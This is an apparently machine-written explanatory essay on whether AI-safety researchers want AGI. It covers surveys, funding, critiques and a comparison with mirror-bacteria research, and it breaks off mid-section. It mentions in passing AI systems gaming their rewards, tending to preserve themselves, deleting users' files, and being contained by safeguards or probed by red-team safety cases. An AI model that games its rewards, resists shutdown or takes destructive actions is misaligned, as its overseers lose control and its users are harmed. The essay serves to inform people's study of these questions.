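# The AI-safety community's intent to build AGI, compared with safety work on technologies not meant to be built

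## Who the AI-safety community is and what it wants

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have the stated goal of building it, as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) noted. Many of the people who think AGI could cause human extinction work for, fund or advise these companies. Critics object that people who fear a technology should try to prevent it, as scientists in some other dangerous fields do. Judging that objection requires knowing who these people are and whether they want AGI, but there is less evidence about what they want than one might expect.

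Definitions of AGI vary, which matters in surveys because someone could want a weaker system and dread a stronger one. *Towards best practices* counts as AGI any system that reaches human performance "across a wide range of cognitive tasks". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts ("p(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe), defines AGI as systems that are better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Such systems would be well on the way to superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

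Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers train a system on examples and rewards instead of writing its aims into it, and a system can earn its rewards in ways nobody intended. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could hold. People dispute what counts as the second kind of loss, because that depends on what a good future would be. If machines ran the world and kept everyone comfortable, for example, some people would call that a catastrophe and others would not.

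The AI-safety community consists of the researchers, funders and advocates, inside and outside AI companies, whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. A builder is a person or organisation working to create AGI, whatever their view of its dangers. Many people in the community are also builders.

### Three kinds of safety work

Engineers test a bridge or an aircraft because somebody wants one. Scientists who study how anthrax would spread as a weapon are trying to detect and prevent attacks, and they would be glad if nobody ever had such a weapon. Other research is meant to inform a choice. For example, researchers model what would happen if a government sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, so that people can decide whether to do it. The bridge engineer succeeds when the bridge opens and stands, and the weapons scientist when there is no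 attack. Research for a decision can succeed even if people decide against the technology.

AI safety includes all of this, sometimes in a single experiment. If a researcher measures whether a model can copy itself onto another computer, the result might help a company fix the model and release it, a campaigner argue for a ban, or a ministry decide what to do. The field's research topics are therefore weak evidence of its purpose.

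In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a definition they call the Safety Conception, which most AI-safety researchers would probably accept. It says that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue that the concept people in the field believe they are using differs from the one that guides their work. In practice, they find, researchers and organisations tend to describe the goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems, and increasingly treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation also aims to reduce harm from AI, yet the field often treats it as marginal or outside its scope. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this is a mistake. They want the field to apply the broad definition,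 judge each effort on its merits, and include people who study social harms in the same political conversations.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are arguing about bias and privacy, not about whether to build AGI, but the two habits they describe also encourage opposite views on that question. If the main concern is extinction, AI starts to look like a biological weapon, and not building it becomes an obvious option. Safety engineering makes AI look more like a bridge, and bridge engineers don't usually ask whether the town should have one. The broad definition doesn't settle whether to build AGI, since it covers any work that aims to reduce harm, from a study of how to enforce a ban to a better filter for a chatbot's answers. Most of the research they go on to survey, though, concerns testing existing systems or making them behave better. Whether to build at all would fall under governance, which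 they mention more briefly.

### How people come into the field

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied the field from the outside in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what it knows. They examined four places where those habits form: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, with roots in effective altruism, longtermism, and the study of existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, so newcomers learn values along with research problems.

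Ahmed and her co-authors open with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, decides to spend a career reducing the danger, and takes a job building large language models at a technology company. They say the story approximates a very real path. It is relevant here because the student starts building AI while still worried about it. However, the study describes how a culture spreads, so it can't show how many of its members want AGI. It also deliberately leaves out most discussion of the neighbouring "AI ethics" community, which concentrates on present-day harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites the study when criticising AI safety for putting speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate and unequally shared ones.

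### How many people, and who pays them

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed public headcount. It estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time jobs, 600 of them technical and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. To reach these figures, the author listed every known organisation, checked its staff page, LinkedIn and published research, and then made an admittedly intuitive guess.

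The two lists include only 110 people at AI companies, a tenth of the field. The technical list has 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, and the other list adds 10 each at OpenAI and DeepMind. One reader of the analysis thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that each revision had also raised the numbers for past years, and suggested that the whole count might be too low by half or more. The author conceded that many company employees might work on safety only some of the time.

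A later count also found that few employees of AI companies work on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, she found roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the earlier analysis counted 25. Hiring may explain some of that gap, but most of it probably comes from differences in who counts as safety staff, which Mentat points out nobody has defined. Using Olson's figure instead of the lower one would raise the companies' share of the field from a tenth to more than a quarter. With either figure, most full-time AI safety workers are outside the companies building AI,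 and safety staff are a minority within them.

Outside the companies, philanthropists and, increasingly, governments fund the field. The largest philanthropic funder has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million for general support, so the field's main donor has also funded an organization trying to build AGI. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried also put large sums into the field in 2022, until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. In government, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office, more in total than it lists at all the companies combined.

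### What researchers say they want

Surveys have mostly asked AI researchers to predict when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to go badly. They have less often asked whether anyone should build it. One survey that came close to asking this went to 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77 per cent put designing systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", and 23 per cent chose the reverse. Some of the 77 per cent may have ranked AGI lower because they thought it was far off, rather than out of caution, since 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it.

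O'Donovan's team ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 77 per cent of them from people in universities or research organisations. Asked whether "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest did neither. The team did not define AGI. Asked what worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent gave an answer about existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. The question allowed only one answer, so the 3 per cent excludes anyone who takes existential risk seriously but worries more about something else, such as fraud. The answers are also more than two years old, which is a long time in this field.

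Survey respondents who think AGI is inevitable were significantly more likely than others to say that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who don't think AGI is coming). These may be different people within the same group, and the survey can't show which belief produces which, but both enthusiasm and fear seem to be more common among people who take AGI seriously. *Why do Experts Disagree* similarly found that the experts least concerned about AI risk were the least familiar with the safety field's basic ideas, such as the argument that systems with quite different goals would all tend to preserve themselves.

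More recent evidence leans towards slowing down. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They did not agree on what governments or companies should do about it. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That majority could include both people who want AGI later, say in 2040 instead of 2028, and people who never want it. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans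 Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) collected five polls in which 55 to 77 per cent of American adults said AI is moving too fast or should slow down.

In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than the 2025 headcount for the entire safety field. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that AI development might move too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

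The signatories ask for a way to slow AI development but don't promise to use it. They selected themselves, and four of the companies alone have more than 11,000 staff, so the statement doesn't show what most employees think. It does show that some of the people building AI want the option to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote in his comment on the statement that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

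### Four attitudes to building AGI

Talk of the community's "intent to build" conflates at least four attitudes. Some people want AGI soon because they expect it to bring cures or wealth, and they see every year of delay as a loss. The 23 per cent who put the direct pursuit of AGI first are probably closest to this view, though that question didn't mention speed. Others want AGI eventually but would wait, perhaps a long time, for better safety methods or institutions. *Pacing the Frontier* fits this second view, since it opens with the hope that AI could bring "a dramatically better future" before it asks for the means to gain more time.

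Someone can accept AGI as unavoidable without wanting it. They may wish that nobody could build it, conclude that somebody will, and go to work for whichever company seems most careful. The 51 per cent who call AGI inevitable can't be used to estimate the size of this group, because some of them may welcome AGI. Measuring it would require asking people whether they would stop AGI if they could, and none of the surveys described here included that question.

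Others in the field oppose building AGI. Some campaign full-time. The 2025 headcount includes 20 jobs at PauseAI and 10 at ControlAI, which press governments to halt or prohibit the most dangerous AI development. Those jobs are about 3 per cent of the field, though surely more people in it oppose AGI than these two groups employ. Opponents also disagree fundamentally with each other, because some would forbid AGI for ever and others only until somebody proves it safe. The latter may want AGI eventually just as much as a patient builder does, but they differ from that builder on how much proof to demand and whether the rest of the world can be made to wait for it.

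## The objection that safety researchers want what they fear

Critics often make this objection in a single sentence, as a charge of hypocrisy. Written out, it takes five premises:

1. Members of the AI-safety community believe that AGI could cause human extinction.
2. Someone who believes that about a technology should try to prevent it, unless prevention is impossible or the benefits justify the risk.
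3. Governments and companies could prevent AGI, or at least delay it for a long time.
4. The benefits of AGI do not justify a risk of extinction.
5. Many members of the community help to build AGI, or help the builders, instead of trying to prevent it.

Conclusion: these people are acting wrongly, and the likeliest explanation is that they want AGI.

The conclusion makes claims about both conduct and motive, but the premises support only the claim about conduct. People could help builders because they want AGI, because they mistakenly think nobody can stop it, or because the job is interesting and pays well. Premise 5 also fits some members much better than others, since most full-time safety staff work outside the companies and a few campaign for a ban. Critics have developed the objection in four main ways. In some versions, they try to show that the motive is a desire for AGI. Other versions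 would count against safety work even if everyone doing it hated the idea of AGI.

### Halting biology but not AI

Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) as insiders: Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. It combines transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to explore ways of living beyond the human), total utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being) and a strong form of longtermism.

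Cremer and Kemp's evidence about AI comes in a discussion of *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years, yet he recommends research into aligned AGI instead of delaying or stopping AGI. In a footnote, they add that existential-risk scholars are often less reluctant to halt research when the danger is biological, as with gain-of-function experiments, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Bans might be more feasible in biology, but Cremer and Kemp have yet to see a convincing argument for that. They suggest the difference could instead be "about desire, not tractability", because AI is central to the techno-utopian picture of the future and gain-of-function work isn't.

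The footnote doesn't name anyone who would stop the virologists but not the AI companies, so the two attitudes may belong to different people. The comparison is also uneven, because a ban on gain-of-function experiments would leave most of biology alone, whereas a ban on AGI would take away what several very rich companies are trying to sell. And a technology is hard to stop when many people want it, which makes it difficult to separate desire from feasibility. A better test would be a technology that risk scholars dislike and other people badly want, and nuclear weapons come close. Governments have kept them for eighty years, and many people who study nuclear war still press for treaties to limit them. Difficulty alone evidently doesn't stop scholars from asking for restraint, which supports Cremer and Kemp's argument.

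Cremer and Kemp also have a good reply to the claim that technology can't be stopped. Many existential-risk scholars favour "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp ask why it should be easier to adjust the speed of many interlinked technologies across the world than to ban a few. Anyone who thinks selective slowing could work already accepts that technology can be slowed. Cremer and Kemp also give a historical example. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. This example is less persuasive because hostile weather modification, unlike AGI, had no prospect of a mass market.

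Events since 2021 count against desire for AGI as the whole explanation. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) recalls that talk of slowing AI was more or less taboo among safety researchers, who feared sounding like Luddites. He traces the weakening of the taboo to essays from 2022, and attributes the change partly to forecasts that powerful AI would arrive sooner and partly to the lack of any convincing plan for alignment. By July 2026, many employees of AI companies were asking for the means to slow down, in *Pacing the Frontier*. Fear of looking foolish can explain why the taboo weakened so quickly, but a wish for AGI can't. Cremer and Kemp are more cautious in their main text than in the footnote, and allow that some scholars may sincerely believe that nobody can control technology.

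### When not building counts as a catastrophe

In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres traces the desire for AGI to a movement Torres calls TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, according to *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026).

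On this account, early members of the movement hoped that people would become a new posthuman species, spread through space and run vast simulations full of happy minds. This would require genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics and, above all, superintelligence. Then they noticed that the same technologies could kill everyone. The obvious answer was to ban them, but a ban would also rule out the utopia. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Torres reads it as meaning any event that would prevent that utopia. On that reading, never building the technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, so a field that exists to prevent such catastrophes would have to ensure that superintelligence is built.

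Some of Bostrom's writing supports Torres. Cremer and Kemp quote his later typology, which lists extinction as only one kind of existential catastrophe. Another is failing to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature and the highest productivity that anyone could achieve. Under this definition, a civilisation that lived in peace and equality for a billion years but never advanced much beyond today's technology would count as a catastrophe, which most people would find very strange. Bostrom also wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would "be nil", which follows from how he had defined that risk.

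But the definition is about permanent failure, so it gives nobody a reason to hurry. Suppose that civilisation could last a billion years and that each year would be equally good. Waiting a century for AGI would lose one ten-millionth of the total. If the wait lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save a hundredth of the total on average, or 100,000 times as much. Someone who cares about the cosmic utopia should therefore be willing to wait for centuries. People who hope that AGI will cure their own cancer, or stop their parents from ageing, have much more reason to rush, whether or not they have read Bostrom.

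Torres also says that "alignment" is just another word for a superintelligence that brings about the utopia. Some of the field's founders may have hoped for that, but as most researchers use the word, it also covers work unrelated to any utopia, such as stopping a coding assistant from deleting its user's files.

Torres contrasts the movement with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Wired* in 2000, Joy called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had in mind the entire fields of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He worried most that their products might copy themselves, so that one mistake could spread without limit. His model was America's unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He conceded that his proposal would be harder to carry out, because companies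 were developing the new technologies for sale, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories. Inspectors would therefore have to work on an unprecedented scale.

The present argument had already taken shape in the early replies to Joy. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these developments were inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, by a founder of the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, dismissed global relinquishment as "obviously unrealistic" while praising the "tremendously beneficial possibilities" of the same technologies. So the people who said nobody could stop the technology also wanted it. That is a good reason to check their claims about feasibility, although Joy, who wanted to stop, agreed that stopping would be very hard.

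### Shared roots, different conclusions

Torres goes further and calls the traditional aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that most people in the movement want posthumans to replace our biological species. Many of them reject handing the world to machines but would like to merge with machines or upload their minds. This is a fair criticism of anyone who holds that view, but it doesn't automatically apply to everyone who works on AI safety, and the surveys in the previous section didn't cover it.

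Häggström partly agrees with Torres. He used to find it absurd to group safety researchers with accelerationists, who think caution is the main obstacle to a good future, but reading Torres helped him understand the idea better. He notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement about extinction risk but "race forward in accelerationist manner". But he rejects the inference that safety researchers who now ask for a slowdown can't be trusted because they share intellectual ancestors with people who want to speed up. He would rather see AI ethics and AI safety form an alliance against the accelerationists.

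Häggström's case against the inference is less developed than his complaint about how Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru argue. He accuses them of cutting the last fourteen words from a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In those words, Hinton said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Häggström, who says his own sympathies are with the safety side, also explains the views of some AI ethicists by their politics. He calls this speculation, but it is the same sort of argument he dislikes in Torres.

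Ozy Brennan gives a better reply to the inference in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label is useful for showing outsiders the assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share, for instance that human minds aren't unique or that the future will soon become very strange. But people who share assumptions can reach opposite conclusions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Torres describes as pivotal in creating the field of AI safety, wants to pause AI research indefinitely. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would have trouble telling Republicans from Democrats, since both want elections and free speech. Many people who work on AI have never heard of the ideologies the label covers.

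Yudkowsky's case counts against the claim that people who want the utopia must want to build AGI. By Torres's own account, Yudkowsky hoped for a "glorious transhumanist future" and still concluded that researchers should stop. Brennan overstates the reply, however. At one point Brennan attributes the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists to questions of fact, such as how likely AI is to kill everyone soon, but by the end of the essay describes it as "entirely and exclusively" about what a utopia should look like. It is surely about both. Two people who agree that AGI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone may still disagree about building it if one expects it to bring paradise and the other expects mostly minor benefits.

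### The fossil-fuel comparison

Some people close to the community have asked the critics' question themselves. In 2022 Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked this way. Safety advocates had helped found the leading AI companies, even though many advocates believed the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody knew how to align it.

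Alexander nonetheless thought the case for turning against the companies was "pretty slim". He argued that shaming them would mostly hurt the companies that could be shamed, and give the lead to others that cared less. He asked whether readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044. (He made up the dates, and admitted that a thirty-year delay might change the answer.) He thought safety researchers would also lose access to the newest models and the goodwill of other AI researchers, who might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He considered regulation too, but worried that American rules wouldn't bind China.

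His reasons are tactical, and some have weakened. A safety researcher who asked for a slowdown in 2022 risked offending the AI companies, but by 2026 some of those companies' leaders had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* replied that Alexander had left out a simpler explanation, which is that safety researchers and the people building AI get along because both want a technological utopia and see AGI as the best tool for reaching it. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment will be. The reply distinguishes environmentalists who want less economic activity, those who want plenty of energy from other sources, and those who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner, for example by scrubbing sulphur from coal smoke. It compares AI-safety researchers to the people scrubbing the smoke, who might well end up founding a fracking company. AI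 Impacts would like more people to work on the equivalent of alternative energy, which would mean curing diseases or colonising space directly, without first building an AGI to do it.

The comparison with coal fits the friendships and careers that connect safety researchers to AI companies. It also fits the economics, because cleaner coal keeps coal plants open and a safer chatbot sells better. It fits the danger less well, because burning coal produces carbon dioxide even when the plant works perfectly, whereas safety researchers think AGI would be dangerous because it might not work as intended. If they could fix that, AGI would be more like an aircraft than a coal plant, and Alexander says the staff of OpenAI and DeepMind probably see it that way. Electricity from wind also does the same work as electricity from coal, while nobody knows how many of the benefits people hope to get from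 AGI could come from specialised systems. Environmentalists can study coal smoke without owning a power station, but much AI-safety research requires access to the newest models, most of which belong to the AI companies.

Even if AI Impacts is right that many safety researchers want AGI, that wouldn't make their work wrong. A surgeon who loves operating can still be right that a patient needs an operation, and the way to find out is to examine the patient. Likewise, whether an AI system could kill everyone, or whether a treaty could hold, doesn't depend on what anyone hopes. The motive matters when other people have to rely on someone's judgment. According to Häggström, Torres worries that safety researchers will join the race as soon as they feel that alignment is good enough. That worry is reasonable, and somebody who has looked forward to AGI for twenty years shouldn't be the only person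 who decides whether it is ready.

### Testing a system that can do anything

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) makes an argument about engineering that would apply even if everyone's motives were pure. It doesn't depend on the history that takes up most of the paper, which traces the ideas behind AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, according to a page about the paper from DAIR, the research institute behind it. An engineer who tests a lift knows that it has to carry, say, eight people up twelve floors, so she can overload it and see what breaks. AGI is supposed to do any task. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design proper tests for such a system, which makes it "unscoped and thus unsafe". They want researchers to build systems with a defined job instead. If they are right, nobody can keep a promise to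 build AGI only if it is safe.

Vague definitions make this worse. The website Globaia lists several builders' definitions from the paper and concludes that each describes a different machine. Responding to a Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said she thinks the concept is too ill-defined for rigorous scientific evaluation, as AI Now Institute's *DeepMind’s 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics* reports. But *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that critics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating AGI as more uniform than it is. An argument against a machine that does everything may not apply to one that does most office work.

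More mainstream sources accept much of the engineering argument. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) acknowledges that testing a general-purpose system in every possible use isn't feasible, and that computer scientists can't guarantee that a system will never do a particular thing. It adds that AI models, unlike most engineered products, have no blueprints, because they learn their abilities from data. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) even calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron", though it advises only that simpler, purpose-built systems may be better in many safety-critical settings.

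One way around the problem is to list the disasters instead of the tasks. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a developer might argue that a system can't cause any unacceptable outcome in a realistic setting. A "red team", thinking like an attacker, first works out how the system or its users could cause such an outcome. It then designs easier tasks that the system would have to master before it could carry out any of those plans. If the system still fails at them after extra training meant to help it succeed, and nothing it learns later changes that, the developer can argue that it isn't capable of the disaster. The red team can do this without knowing what customers will use the system for, but it has to think of every dangerous plan, which is unlikely, according to the paper.

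This works best for weak systems. An AGI would pass many of the red team's tasks, so its developer would have to argue instead, for example, that safeguards would contain it or that it wouldn't misuse its abilities. Those arguments require an understanding of the system's inner workings that developers mostly lack, according to the interim report. So Gebru and Torres have a strong case against promising safe AGI with present methods, but they haven't shown that no future method could work. Such a method might not require testing every situation. People fly in airliners that nobody has tested in every possible storm, because engineers understand how wings fail.

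### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety work could increase the danger. They ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because it would let her climb higher before she falls, and she may then die instead of breaking a few bones.

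Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen at some point. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. Third, safety measures postpone the first failure, so they raise the power we should expect AI to have when it happens. Fourth, we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse. Together, these premises imply that we shouldn't provide AI safety. They don't think the argument applies to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous. They present the argument as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but hardly anyone can believe the conclusion, and they invite readers to say which premise is false.

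Optimists deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because AI systems become more powerful in the meantime and the eventual disaster is worse. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, since safety always depends at some point on fallible people, such as the regulators who write the rules. Safety also requires precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI itself helps with safety, its powers to protect and to harm may grow together. In that case, its power to harm will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later that happens, the worse the damage will be.

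Suppose that without safety work, an early failure would kill 10,000 people and end AI development. With safety work, the early failure doesn't happen, but a later one kills all eight billion of us with probability *q*. Counting only deaths, safety work is worthwhile if *q* is below 1 in 800,000 (10,000 divided by eight billion), which no one can promise. If the early failure would kill a billion people, however, *q* only has to be below one in eight. The argument against safety work is therefore strongest if the early failures are small but frightening enough to make everyone stop developing AI.

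That last condition is doubtful. After an accident that killed 10,000 people, companies would probably fix the fault and carry on, and the fix would itself be a safety measure. This kind of objection comes from "holists", the paper's name for people who look beyond the first failure. Some say a serious failure would teach people enough to prevent later ones. The paper replies, using its climbing analogy, that if chalk is bad for one climb it is bad for every climb, but it admits to having no decisive argument against someone who thinks a big enough fall would end all climbing forever. Other holists say the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, which the paper treats as a reckless gamble. Still others think the catastrophe is coming anyway, so we might as well prevent smaller disasters on the way. The paper concedes that the calculation then becomes complicated, but warns that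 if AI seems safe it will attract more money, and the catastrophe might come sooner.

The remaining reply is mitigation, which means reducing the damage a failure does, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they think mitigation would fail against the largest disasters for much the same reasons as prevention, and might also make failures worse by postponing them. They allow for an exception, which they illustrate with handles fixed to the rock. Giving the climber these could be a great idea, because they would help her get higher but would also let her slow her fall.

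The argument is persuasive mainly because it assumes that AI development will continue. In the climbing analogy, the onlooker can give or withhold chalk, but nobody considers telling the climber to come down. The paper mentions, as a reply for others to explore, that people might choose not to develop extremely powerful AI, and it lists a ban on some research and limits on hardware among the policies that might follow from its view. Halting development is also a safety measure, and it keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so the argument doesn't condemn safety work in general. It is a warning about capability spillover, the extent to which safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or easier to sell. A method for detecting secret attempts to train a banned system probably has little spillover. A method for making AI agents reliable enough to run a bank probably has a lot, even if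 the researcher who invents it would rather nobody ever built AGI.

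## Mirror bacteria: scientists who stopped before building

Cremer and Kemp suspected that scholars of existential risk find it easiest to give up technologies they never wanted. Mirror bacteria are a useful test of this, because several scientists who now oppose making them had hoped to do so. A mirror bacterium is a hypothetical cell whose molecules are mirror images of the ones in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create one. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), came with a 299-page technical report.

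### Why a reversed cell could be dangerous

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. Life overwhelmingly uses one form of each building block: right-handed units in DNA and RNA, and left-handed amino acids in proteins. A mirror organism, built from the opposite forms, could only come from a laboratory, because evolution moves in small steps and couldn't reverse everything in a cell at once. By itself, it would work as well as the ordinary bacterium it copied, but its interactions with everything around it would be dangerous.

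Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he looked at the steps that come before antibodies. He told Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that the receptors on cells that detect invaders are themselves chiral, so these cells might never alert the rest of the immune system. Adamala and colleagues cite some experimental support for this. Immune systems normally cut an invader's proteins into pieces and display them, but in the experiments mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

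Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If the body couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They could do this without first adapting to it, so one strain might infect people, livestock and perhaps crops, although scientists know less about plant immune systems.

Outside the body, viruses called phages kill huge numbers of bacteria. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, is "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist normal phages, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Many other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble eating much of what ordinary bacteria eat, but some nutrients have no handedness, and according to the paper, many natural environments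 contain enough of these to sustain mirror bacteria.

The authors regard resistance to phages as certain and immune evasion as likely. They say they "cannot rule out" the worst case, in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species.

Scientists could try to contain the bacteria by making them depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and other people could copy the work without it. Medicine would offer limited protection, partly because nobody could vaccinate every wild animal and plant. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that a few existing antibiotics might work and that researchers could probably develop vaccines for people.

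In 2024 the authors thought the ability to make such a cell was at least ten years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the research organisation RAND, estimates that it is ten to 30 years away. James Smith, another of the 2024 authors, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that people estimate the cost at between $500 million and $1 billion, which would be a lot for a university but not for a government.

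### How the builders changed their minds

Scientists warned about mirror life before anyone seriously tried to make it. In 1992, after a team reported the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University wrote to *Science* that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. They added that people who synthesise life "need to consider these matters in detail before getting started". Hardly anyone considered them in the 33 years before Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, quoted that line to a workshop.

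In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who builds synthetic cells, told Ornes that everybody there thought the idea was cool. He also recalled that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended. That year the foundation awarded two grants, totalling nearly $4 million, "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Chinese and German funders also paid for mirror biology research.

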